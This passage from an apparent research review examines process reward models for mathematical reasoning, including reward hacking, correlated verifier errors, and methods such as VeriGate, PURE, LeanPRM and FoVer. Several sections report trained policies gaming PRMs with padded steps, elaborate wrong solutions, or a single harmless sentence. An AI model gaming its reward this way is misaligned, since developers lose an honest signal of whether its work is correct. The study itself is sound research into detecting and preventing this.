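In the main experiment, Tiwari and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on problems from AIME 2024, with a PRM's score as the only reward. They used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which samples several solutions to a problem and rewards each one according to how far it scores above the group's average.

With the smaller Skywork PRM, the average score rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, while accuracy peaked at 3 to 4%. With the Qwen PRM, the score reached 1.0 within 100 training steps and accuracy fell to 0%. AIME is very hard for a model this small, so accuracy might have stayed low even with an accurate reward. The scores approaching their maximum while nearly all the answers were wrong is clearer evidence of a problem.

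The policy exploited the Skywork PRM by writing elaborate but wrong solutions, and the Qwen PRM by answering every problem with the single sentence "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." That sentence contains no mistake, so a PRM that checks for wrong steps will not reject it.

To find out how much of the Skywork gain came from style, Tiwari and colleagues reworded the trained policy's solutions to AIME 2025 problems while keeping the mathematics the same. The untrained policy's solutions scored 0.246 on average, the trained policy's scored 0.641, and the reworded ones scored 0.472. The share of the gain that disappeared is

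(0.641 − 0.472) / (0.641 − 0.246) = 0.169 / 0.395 = 43%

Rewording ordinary solutions hardly changed the larger Skywork PRM's scores, so the drop probably reflects phrasing that the policy learned in training. The other 57% survived rewording but doesn't necessarily reflect better reasoning. The 43% figure applies only to the smaller Skywork PRM.

The Qwen PRM had resisted the direct search for high-scoring text, but the policy exploited it sooner than the Skywork PRM. Passing one kind of attack test therefore does not guarantee that a PRM will resist exploitation during training.

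### How training creates the match

Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models*, use a standard formula for where this kind of training leads. If training maximises the score r, minus a penalty of strength β for moving away from the starting policy π₀, the best policy writes a solution y with a probability proportional to

π₀(y)·exp(r(y)/β)

In a hypothetical example, a policy solves a problem 10% of the time. The PRM scores its correct solutions 0.8 and most of its wrong ones 0.2, but 1% of all the policy's solutions are wrong but score 1. The table shows what the formula predicts as the penalty weakens.

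| Penalty β | Right | Wrong, scored 0.2 | Wrong, scored 1 | PRM's FPR on this policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10% | 89% | 1% | 1% |
| 0.2 | 58% | 26% | 16% | 38% |
| 0.1 | 57% | 1% | 42% | 97% |
| 0.05 | 15% | 0% | 85% | 100% |

The PRM is the same in every row. Its false positive rate rises because the policy's wrong solutions have changed. Accuracy rises at first, so a developer who stopped early would see only an improvement.

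In *VeriGate*, Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026) provide some direct evidence of a match that training created. They trained one policy on the Qwen PRM's scores alone and another with their own method, which limits the PRM's role. They then scored both policies' solutions with the Qwen PRM and with Math-Shepherd's PRM, which was not used in this training.

| Training reward | Score from Qwen PRM | Score from Math-Shepherd PRM | Right answers |
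|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen PRM only | 0.508 | 0.033 | 1.7% |
| VeriGate | 0.201 | 0.142 | 1.6% |

About 98% of both policies' answers were wrong. The first policy's solutions scored much higher than the second's on the PRM the first had trained against, but lower on the other PRM. General leniency can't explain this reversal, and neither can a shared backbone, since both policies are Qwen models. However, Agrawal and colleagues don't report scores from before training, and some of the difference could come from steps that really were better.

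### Random errors and errors a policy can reproduce

*Checking the Checkers*, the review of 58 studies of verifier errors, separates random errors from systematic ones. Random errors depend on nothing in the response except whether it is right, while systematic errors depend on some other property, such as a keyword or a format. A policy can exploit a systematic false positive if it can produce the property that triggers it often enough for training to reinforce that property.

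Random errors mostly slow learning. If r* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the average reward is

FPR + (TPR − FPR)·r*

GRPO subtracts the group's average, which removes the first term. The remainder points in the right direction as long as TPR exceeds FPR, but it is weaker. In one study that the review covers, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with rewards flipped for 40% of the questions still reached 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% with correct rewards. Other models tolerate less flipping, and a Llama model's training collapsed at 30%.

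Exploitable errors can do far more damage. In another study, the verifier wrongly accepted any answer containing the word "python", and accuracy on arithmetic tasks fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a correct verifier. When a similar trigger worked only half the time, the policy didn't learn to use it.

A fixed PRM always gives the same text the same score, so its false positives depend only on the text. They can harm training only if the policy generates that text. A policy can therefore learn to exploit an error that is rare at the start, so a low false positive rate on a fixed set of solutions gives little protection. Most of the evidence comes from one model family, though, since 44 of the 46 training studies in the review used Qwen.

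### Errors within a group of samples

A common defense of GRPO's comparison with the group average, that it smooths out verifier errors, holds only if the errors within a group are fairly independent. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (Xin, 2026) found an intraclass correlation of 0.53 among these errors in 24,998 groups of eight solutions by a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. By the formula for effective votes in the first section, eight solutions then carry about as much information about the verifier's errors as 1.7 independent ones.

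The verifiers were four rule-based programs that compare a final answer with the answer key, so the figure doesn't apply directly to PRMs. Their errors clustered strongly for answers with fractions or square roots and hardly at all for answers with units. Xin also couldn't separate the effect of a shared answer format from the effect of a shared problem, because all eight solutions in a group are for the same problem.

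If a PRM's errors cluster in the same way, their effect on training depends on how many of the group's solutions they affect. Suppose all eight solutions are wrong and the PRM scores one of them 1 and the rest 0. After GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, the accepted solution gets an advantage of about +2.6 and the others −0.4, so the policy moves quickly towards the accepted solution's mistake. Once all eight solutions contain that mistake and score 1, every advantage is 0, and the reward neither reinforces the mistake nor discourages it.

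### Why false positives do more harm

Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues use the precision ceiling from the first section to compare the two kinds of error in best-of-N. Suppose 20% of a policy's solutions are right. If a verifier accepts all of those and 30% of the wrong ones, accuracy can't exceed 45%. If it instead rejects 30% of the right solutions and all the wrong ones, accuracy approaches 100% with more samples. This verifier needs 20 samples to reach 95%, compared with 14 for a perfect verifier.

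The contrast is this sharp only when a verifier makes one kind of error. If it makes both, the ceiling depends on the ratio of its true positive rate to its false positive rate, so rejecting correct solutions also lowers the ceiling. During training, false negatives can also strengthen a policy's incentive to give an empty answer, one that doesn't attempt the problem, if its real attempts rarely score high.

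Agrawal and colleagues trace false positives partly to unbalanced training data. In PRM800K, 73% of the labelled steps are correct, although only 14% of the solutions are, so a PRM can do well in training by accepting most steps. Their method, called PRISM, instead trains on pairs of steps that follow the same earlier text, with the penalty

−log σ(r(right step) − r(wrong step))

Some pairs come from PRM800K's human labels. For others, PRISM takes a later step from the same solution and treats it as a wrong next step because it comes too early. This gives about 220,000 pairs without new labelling.

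The table shows the effect on Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, measured on individual steps from the benchmark PRMBench.

| | Original PRM | After PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong steps accepted | 69.3% | 47.1% |
| Right steps rejected | 4.3% | 12.7% |

The ratio of TPR to FPR rose from about 1.4 to 1.9, so the improvement did not come only from a stricter threshold. On ProcessBench, however, the retrained PRM located more errors but accepted fewer sound solutions. Its F1 rose slightly on GSM8K and fell by 0.2 to 1.9 points on the other three problem sets.

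Agrawal and colleagues then used each PRM as the reward for training a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen policy. GSM8K accuracy was 31.2% with the original PRM and 42.5% with the PRISM version. In the VeriGate experiments, which include the same run with the original PRM, a reward based on answer keys gave 71.1%. PRISM therefore closed about a quarter of the gap between the original PRM and the answer-key reward.

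PRISM also discards pairs in which the PRM already scores the wrong step above the right one, because it treats them as too difficult to learn from reliably. These pairs matter most for shared errors. OpenAI's labelling for PRM800K, by contrast, gave priority to such mistakes.

### Adding up step scores or taking the lowest

A policy that trains on step scores also needs a rule for combining them. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) points out that reinforcement learning usually adds up future rewards, which lets good steps offset bad ones. Suppose a sound step scores 0.9 and a wrong one −0.8. A correct three-step solution totals 2.7. A wrong solution with one bad step and six harmless sentences about the problem, each scoring 0.9, totals 4.6, so the policy learns to pad its solutions with such sentences.

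Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) observed this in *Stop Summation*. In one of their examples, the policy wrote three introductory steps and then a solution with errors. Adding up the scores made the introductory steps more likely and the incorrect solution steps less likely, and the policy learned to describe its approach without solving the problem.

Their alternative, called PURE, scores a solution by its lowest step. Each step up to and including the worst one gets the minimum as its return, and later steps get 0. In practice, PURE multiplies each step's score r_i by a weight

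exp(−r_i/T) / Σ exp(−r_j/T)

and then adds up the results as usual. With T = 0.1, the lowest score gets nearly all the weight. In the invented example, the correct solution gets about 0.9 and the padded one −0.8.

Cheng and colleagues trained a PRM on PRM800K, starting from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and used it to train three Qwen policies. Training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the sum of the PRM's scores collapsed at training step 25. Training it on the minimum score remained stable for more than 200 steps and reached the same accuracy on MATH-500 as training on answer keys in about 30% as many steps. The table gives average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks.

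| Policy | Before training | PRM only (minimum) | Answer keys only | PRM, plus answer keys for 10% of problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6% | 45.6% | 43.8% | 47.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5% | 49.3% | 48.3% | 53.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5% | 40.3% | 40.6% | 43.3% |

These figures come from the best version of each policy saved during training, so they leave out what happened later. Every policy trained on the PRM alone eventually exploited it, at step 270 in the run that Cheng and colleagues show. The 53.3% is also less reliable than it looks, because its whole lead over the PRM-only version comes from a jump on one small benchmark, AMC 2023.

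The late failures were answers such as "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing at all. A PRM scores each step using only the text up to that point, so a sentence's score can't depend on whether a solution follows. Taking the minimum of the step scores strengthens the incentive to exploit this, because adding a step can lower the minimum but never raise it. Tiwari and colleagues also used the minimum for the Qwen PRM, and their policy ended up producing one harmless sentence.

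Ding, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *PRPO*, didn't use the minimum and still found that training on process rewards alone shortened the answers to meaningless strings. They believe that low scores early in a solution make the policy less likely to continue. To fix this, they add an answer-based reward to every token's process reward. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B trained this way reached 64.4% accuracy on MATH-500, compared with 61.2% using answer-based rewards alone and 64.2% using PURE.

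Adding rewards from an answer key doesn't prevent every failure. When Cheng and colleagues doubled the weight of the process rewards in a run that used both, the policy began to write long, repetitive solutions that ended in correct answers. These solutions earned both kinds of reward, and training collapsed within five updates.

### Why DeepSeek did without PRMs

DeepSeek avoided PRMs when it trained its reasoning model R1 with large-scale reinforcement learning. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) explains that steps in general reasoning are hard to define and hard to check. Labels from models may not be good enough, and labels from people don't scale. The paper also calls reward hacking inevitable once a PRM supplies the reward, and says that retraining the PRM would use more resources and complicate training.

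The objection applies only to training. *DeepSeek-R1* grants that PRMs rank finished answers well and can help guide a search, and it says its failed attempts don't prove the approach can't work. It gives no accuracy figures for those attempts. DeepSeek later trained its proof-writing system, DeepSeekMath-V2, against a learned verifier.

### Retraining the PRM on fresh solutions

If the policy's wrong solutions change during training, the PRM can learn from the new ones. Cheng and colleagues call this essential but didn't test it. PRIME updates its PRM this way, and *Checking the Checkers* cites the PRIME paper's finding that a PRM loses accuracy during training if it isn't updated. But PRIME also uses answer-based rewards, so it is unclear whether updating the PRM would be enough on its own.

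The evidence is clearer for language-model judges that give one verdict per answer. *Checking the Checkers* reports retraining such judges on short strings they had wrongly accepted. During later policy training, the average number of false positives fell from 655 to 42, and all eight collapses caused by false positives disappeared. Retraining removed the known exploits, but a new search found other strings that the retrained judges accepted 9 to 31% of the time.

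For a PRM, the result would also depend on the labels. If the policy has learned to write only the harmless opening sentence, a label based on the final answer would be a failure, but a rollout label could be a success, because a completer continuing from that sentence may well solve the problem. To score it as a failure, the PRM would have to learn that the solution ends there.

### Using the PRM only when every answer fails

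VeriGate keeps the PRM fixed and uses its scores only for some problems. For each problem, the policy samples a group of solutions and a program checks the final answers. If some are right and some wrong, training uses only the program's verdicts. If all are right, there is nothing to correct. If all are wrong, GRPO has no differences in the verdicts to learn from, so VeriGate uses the PRM's scores.

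On MATH, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen policy produced all-wrong groups for 46% of the problems before training and 40% after one pass through the data. For these groups, VeriGate gives each step the sum of the PRM's scores from that step to the end and compares this sum with the average over all the steps in the group.

The table shows results for the 1.5-billion-parameter policy with the Qwen PRM. The last column averages six benchmarks.

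| Training reward | GSM8K | MATH-500 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer keys only | 71.1% | 39.8% | 24.8% |
| PRM only, product of step scores | 31.2% | 14.2% | 10.0% |
| PRM only, VeriGate's step rewards | 67.7% | 34.0% | 21.7% |
| Answer keys, with the product when all fail | 71.0% | 39.6% | 26.7% |
| VeriGate | 72.1% | 41.6% | 27.8% |

The main benefit is that the policy no longer collapses. Compared with answer keys alone, VeriGate gained 3.0 points on average for this policy and 1.6 for a 7-billion-parameter one. Agrawal and colleagues report gains of about 20% and 12% because they average the relative improvements on each benchmark. Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO that uses no PRM, averaged 26.6%, so better use of the answer keys can achieve more than half of the gain. The larger policy didn't collapse even when it trained on the PRM alone, and scored 92.0% on GSM8K, compared with 92.3%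 with answer keys.

Agrawal and colleagues prove that VeriGate is unaffected by shifting or rescaling all the step rewards for a problem equally. This rules out exploits that raise every solution's rewards in the same way, but not padding in one solution, which raises the sums for that solution's earlier steps relative to the rest of the group.

The gate also lets the PRM determine the reward where shared errors are most likely. When every sampled answer is wrong, the policy may be making the same mistake each time, and a PRM that shares its backbone may score that mistake as correct. Training would then reinforce the mistake until the policy happened to produce a right answer, when the answer key would again determine the reward.

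## Labels from proof checkers and executed code

Proof checkers and ordinary programs can check a single step of reasoning without a language model's judgement. A PRM trained on their results should not learn the mistakes of a completer or a judging model. But a language model usually has to translate the reasoning into a form the tool can read, and the PRM still starts from a pretrained backbone.

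### Pairing sentences with Lean code

Lean is a proof assistant, a program that checks proofs written in its own formal language. *LeanPRM* uses it to label proofs written in ordinary language. The project took about 17,800 theorem statements from public collections of formal mathematics and had Claude Sonnet 5 (Claude Opus 4.8 for an earlier part) write a proof of each. Every step pairs a sentence of ordinary mathematics with the Lean code meant to carry it out. If a proof repeated the error from the first section's algebra example, the sentence would give 5x = 6x − 7, and Lean would reject the code meant to derive that equation from 5x = 2(3x − 7).

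Claude writes the whole proof without seeing Lean's output, because it would otherwise fix its mistakes before they could be labeled. The prompt doesn't ask for mistakes, so the errors are ones Claude made while trying to prove the theorem.

Steps before the first failure in Lean count as correct, and the failing step and all later ones count as wrong. Code can also fail when the mathematics is sound, for example because of a misused command. A second model call therefore uses Lean's error message to classify the failure as mathematical or purely formal, and may try once to repair a formal one. If the whole proof passes, this call checks that the sentences state the same mathematics as the code. The filtered dataset has 152,005 labelled steps from 10,634 proofs, 4,264 of them flawed. The project set 200 proofs aside as a benchmark, LeanPRM-Bench.

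The verifiers are Qwen3 models with 0.6, 4 and 8 billion parameters, and they read only the ordinary-language version. Each writes out its reasoning, labels every step and gives a verdict on the whole proof. The project trained them with GRPO, the reinforcement-learning method described in the previous section. When a proof contains an error, the main part of the reward is

(share of correct steps accepted) × (share of wrong steps rejected)

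A verifier that accepts everything gets 0 for this part. If the last two of six steps are wrong and the verifier flags only the sixth, it gets 1 × 1/2 = 0.5.

### Lean labels compared with human labels

The table compares versions of the 4-billion-parameter model. The two trained versions had the same recipe and the same number of updates.

| Benchmark and measure | Untrained | PRM800K's human labels | Lean labels |
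|---|---|---|---|
| LeanPRM-Bench, proofs with every step labelled correctly | 48.2 | 60.3 | 74.7 |
| Hard2Verify, balanced accuracy on whole solutions | 37.1 | 63.1 | 72.8 |
| IMO-GradingBench, balanced accuracy on whole proofs | 53.8 | 57.0 | 66.4 |
| PRMBench, accuracy on the first error | 42.5 | 43.3 | 47.4 |
| ProcessBench, F1 | 74.3 | 83.0 | 74.9 |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the true positive rate and the true negative rate. It can fall below 50 here because answers in the wrong format count as errors.

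The Lean labels did better on four benchmarks and clearly worse on ProcessBench. *LeanPRM* suggests that the ProcessBench result mostly reflects a difference in conventions, since its labels penalise even true steps that lack a justification. The verifier is still weak in absolute terms. When it chose among 16 olympiad proofs, it picked a correct one 35.9% of the time, compared with 32.4% for a random choice and 33.2% for the PRM800K version.

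This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the label source. The Lean-labelled data consist of proofs by recent Claude models, while PRM800K consists of an early GPT-4 model's solutions to problems with short answers. *Checking the Checkers* also cites an estimate that about 20% of PRM800K's labels are wrong. Isolating the effect of Lean would require training another verifier on the same proofs with labels from a judging model, which the project didn't do.

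### When the code and the sentence differ

Lean produces the labels by checking code, but the verifier is trained on the sentences, so a label may not fit its sentence. To test how well they fit, the project had Claude Opus 5 judge some of the proofs without seeing the labels. It disputed one of the 52 proofs labelled correct and found no error in 20 of the 47 labelled flawed. A further audit of individual steps traced much of this disagreement to failures in the code, and the project removed the categories of error where those failures were most common. In the two largest remaining categories, Claude Opus 5 still considered 13 of 30 rejected steps sound.

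*LeanPRM* attributes most of these cases to sound steps whose code failed for formal reasons. However, the auditor comes from the same family as the models that wrote the proofs, so it may share their mistakes and label some wrong steps as sound. Outside labels are most valuable for these steps. An audit by mathematicians could distinguish them from the steps that are actually sound.

One published example looks like a real mismatch between a written proof step and its Lean version. The theorem is that among any 1,985 different whole numbers whose prime factors are all below 26, some four multiply to a perfect fourth power. Step 5 of Claude's proof repeatedly removes two numbers whose product is a square. This is possible as long as more than 512 numbers remain, so the step seems sound. But the Lean code identifies each pair by the square root of its product, and two pairs can have the same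 root, as 2 × 8 and 1 × 16 do. The count of pairs could then come out too low, and Lean rejected the step.

In the prose, this mistake appears only in step 6, the first step that Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol flagged. The benchmark marked both as wrong because its label puts the first error at step 5. A version of the Lean-trained verifier that was trained for longer flagged step 5, so its apparent success may come from learning what tends to fail in Lean.

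The opposite mismatch could reintroduce shared errors. If a sentence skips a necessary argument but the code supplies it, Lean accepts the step. Only the second model call can then catch the gap, and it may miss it, as the model that wrote the sentence did.

Translating the problem itself carries a similar risk. As *Checking the Checkers* points out, Lean can verify that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement expresses the intended problem. The survey cites a system that translates answers into formal statements before proving them, and about 15% of the answers it accepts are wrong. LeanPRM largely avoids this risk by starting from statements that are already formal.

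### FoVer: training on the formal text itself

*Efficient PRM Training Data Synthesis via Formal Verification* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces FoVer, which avoids mismatched labels by training the PRM on the same text that a formal tool checks. The researchers then test whether the PRM can judge ordinary language. FoVer uses two tools, Z3, a solver that can test whether a set of logical statements can all be true together, and Isabelle, a proof assistant like Lean.

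To check a logical step, Z3 combines the step's premises with the negation of its conclusion. If these can't all be true, the step is valid. For example, a step that concludes C from B and "A implies B" is invalid, because both premises can be true while C is false.

Isabelle normally stops at the first error. To check every step, Kamoi and colleagues run it once per step and replace the proofs of the other steps with a placeholder that Isabelle accepts. Each label therefore shows whether a step follows from the earlier ones, even if those are wrong. In the algebra example, FoVer would label step 5 correct because x = 7 follows from the wrong equation in step 4, whereas LeanPRM would label it wrong.

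Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B generated the training solutions and also served as PRM backbones. The dataset has 40,000 steps, half of them wrong. The table compares each PRM with its untrained backbone. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen correct step scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one.

| Backbone | ProcessBench AUROC | Best-of-7, mathematics | Best-of-7, logic |
|---|---|---|---|
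| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.4 → 77.3 | 53.0% → 54.7% | 48.9% → 50.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 75.9 → 85.8 | 64.8% → 66.2% | 54.2% → 56.6% |

Training on formal text clearly improved the PRMs' judgement of ordinary text, although the gains in choosing answers were small. The training could also make the PRMs too strict. For example, it lowered the Llama PRM's score from 1.00 to 0.68 for a step that rounded 5.444… to 5.44.

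FoVer still relies on a language model, Qwen2.5 7B, to translate math word problems into Isabelle statements. One published statement calculates a man's age in 2010 by adding 2010 − 2022 + 2005 to his current age, which would make him about 2,000 years old. Isabelle's labels for the proof that follows are still correct, because the PRM sees the same faulty statement. But this doesn't train the PRM to notice when an equation misrepresents the problem, so it has to rely on its backbone for that.

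*Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (2026) also starts from formal problems, generating about a million reasoning steps from planning puzzles with precisely defined rules. Adding these steps to existing PRM training sets improved results in mathematics and other areas.

### Running code before judging a step

A PRM can also use a tool while it judges. *GenPRM* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trains a generative PRM that analyses each step in words, writes a short Python program to check it, runs the program, and then gives its verdict. For step 4 of the algebra example, the program could expand 2(3x − 7) and get 6x − 14, which contradicts the 6x − 7 in the solution.

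Zhao and colleagues get their labels from sampled continuations, not from running code. Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct samples 32 to 128 continuations per step, and the step counts as correct if the success rate after it is at least 0.8 times the rate before it. This rule catches some mistakes that the model can repair in its continuations. Suppose the success rate falls from 60% to 20% when a solution treats 481 as prime. The ratio is 0.33, so the step counts as wrong, whereas Math-Shepherd's hard label would usually be positive. Zhao and colleagues then discard every solution on which a judging model disagrees with any of the labels, which removes about 51% of the candidates.

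Only 23,000 training examples remained, all from MATH. With several sampled verdicts per step, the 7-billion-parameter GenPRM still scored higher on ProcessBench than Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B.

Running code protects the PRM against miscalculating but not against misreading the problem. If the policy turns the algebra problem's "7 less than 3 times the numerator" into 3(x − 7) and the PRM misreads the phrase the same way, the PRM's program will confirm every later calculation.

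### Separating calculation from meaning

In *Neuro-symbolic PRM* (Zi, Xu and colleagues, 2026), the policy writes each step as an operation on named quantities, and a program recalculates the result and checks the units. Only steps that pass go to the PRM, which judges whether they make sense for the problem.

The PRM can't use arithmetic errors to tell the correct steps in its training data from the incorrect ones. GPT-5.2 selects correct steps and proposes ways to make them wrong, such as replacing a starting speed with a final speed. A solver then recalculates the result so that the altered step still passes the program's checks. The training set contains 140,000 correct steps and 140,000 incorrect ones made this way.

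To measure the checker's contribution, Zi and colleagues ran the system without it.

| Test | With the checker | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| ProcessBench F1 | 74.2 | 68.8 |
| PRMBench, average for its sensitivity category | 77.3 | 73.3 |
| Best-of-8 accuracy | 51.5% | 47.8% |

A majority vote scored 48.1% on the best-of-8 test, so the PRM was useful there only with the checker. A checker might help an ordinary PRM less, because this one never learned to look for calculation errors. The full system scored only slightly higher than Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B on ProcessBench (74.2 against 73.5).

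Before the policy starts, Llama-3-8B-Instruct extracts the known quantities from the problem. It got all of them right in 95.2% of cases. In the rest, the checker can accept correct calculations that use wrong or missing inputs. The policy also chooses which formula to apply, and only the PRM can flag a wrong choice. The policy and the PRM are both Qwen2.5-Math models, and their shared backbone could matter most for the errors that the checker can't catch and leaves to the PRM.

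### More checks by the same model

*ScalePRM* (Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues, 2025) uses no outside tool, human labels or answer keys. Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct writes eight solutions to each of 8,000 problems, and Qwen3-32B checks every solution 16 times. A majority vote labels each step. The PRM, also built on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, then learns from a check that agrees with the majority on every step.

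| Source of labels | PRM's ProcessBench F1 |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, one check | 63.9 |
| Qwen3-32B, one check with the answer key | 66.4 |
| Qwen3-32B, majority of 16 checks | 67.5 |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, one check | 61.8 |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, majority of 16 checks | 65.1 |

Voting helped more than giving the model the answer. Rahman and colleagues explain that a model given the answer tends to accept flawed steps when the solution ends correctly and reject sound ones when it doesn't. When they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with rewards from one of their PRMs, it averaged 47.4% on six benchmarks, compared with 43.9% with rewards from answer keys.

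They labelled 788 steps themselves. Single checks agreed with their labels 76% of the time and the majority of 16 checks agreed 89% of the time, so voting removed roughly half of the disagreements. If all steps were equally hard and the checks made independent errors, the majority would be right almost 99% of the time. Most of the remaining disagreements therefore seem to be errors that Qwen3-32B repeats, or steps where the human labels are debatable. Voting helped more here than on Hard2Verify's proofs, where a majority of short checks did no better than one, but the repeated errors still enter the training data.

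Suppose a policy is right half the time on every problem, and a verifier has a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 20%. The table shows how much the verifier's precision, averaged over problems, depends on whether errors repeat.

| Where the false positives fall | One verdict | Majority of five |
|---|---|---|
| Independently, on any problem | 82% | 94% |
| On every wrong answer to a fixed fifth of the problems | 89.5% | 90% |

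In the first row, voting cuts the FPR from 20% to about 6%. In the second, all five verdicts accept the same wrong answers, so voting raises precision on the affected problems only from 47% to 50%, by recovering some right answers that a single verdict would have rejected. (The second row starts higher because the verifier makes no false positives on the other problems.) Combining one verdict with a single outside check would do more, raising the average to 96% if the check accepted every right answer and rejected 80% of the wrong answers on the affected problems.

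### Nine judges and about two votes

Using different models doesn't guarantee independent errors either. *Checking the Checkers* cites Kohli's finding, from the main test described in the first section, that nine leading language-model judges together provide about two effective votes. A second test, in which the same judges picked the better of two responses, gave a similar figure (1.99). Neither test involved judging mathematical steps, so the result may not apply to PRMs.

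In the main test, the panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single judge was right 71.8% of the time. Kohli estimates that the majority would have been right about 94% of the time if the judges had been independent, with the same individual error rates. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, where fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time.

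Choosing judges from different companies hardly helped. Pairs from the same family had only slightly more correlated errors than other pairs, and the three most correlated pairs were all from different families, the most correlated being Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Asking the judges to reason first reduced the panel's effective votes from 2.18 to 1.94. Kohli tried giving more weight to the more accurate judges, but this raised accuracy only to 72.2%.

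### The backbone still matters

A proof checker can mark a step as wrong even when every available language model would accept it, and there is some evidence that a PRM can learn from such labels. Three Claude models and GPT-5.6 Sol all mislabelled the same 26 proofs in LeanPRM-Bench. The untrained Qwen3-4B labelled 7.7% of these proofs correctly at every step, and the version trained longest on Lean-based labels did so for 29.5%. But some of this gain reflects LeanPRM's conventions, and one of the 26 proofs is the doubtful example about fourth powers.

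The LeanPRM and FoVer verifiers score new solutions without a proof checker, so their ability to detect mistakes depends on their backbone and on what they learned from the labels. Outside labels can therefore largely prevent shared errors that come from the labels, but not those that come from the backbone. Tools that run at scoring time also reduce shared errors from the backbone, but only those that a program can detect.

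| Method | What decides the training labels | Who wrote the training solutions | PRM's backbone |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeanPRM | Lean, with Claude sorting the failures | Claude | Qwen3 |
| FoVer | Z3 and Isabelle | Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B or Qwen2.5 7B |
| GenPRM | Qwen rollouts and a judging model | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | DeepSeek-R1-Distill |
| Neuro-symbolic PRM | GPT-5.2 and a solver | Mainly Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
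| ScalePRM | Repeated checks by Qwen3-32B | Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct |

None of these projects reports how strongly the PRM's errors still correlate with the policy's. Measuring this correlation would require something like the crossed experiment described earlier.

FoVer comes closest to having the models needed for this experiment. It has a Llama PRM and a Qwen PRM, both trained on labels that neither backbone produced, and it has solutions from both policies. But in the reported best-of-7 results, each PRM seems to have scored only its own backbone's solutions. To test the effect of the backbone, each PRM would also have to score the other policy's solutions to the same problems.
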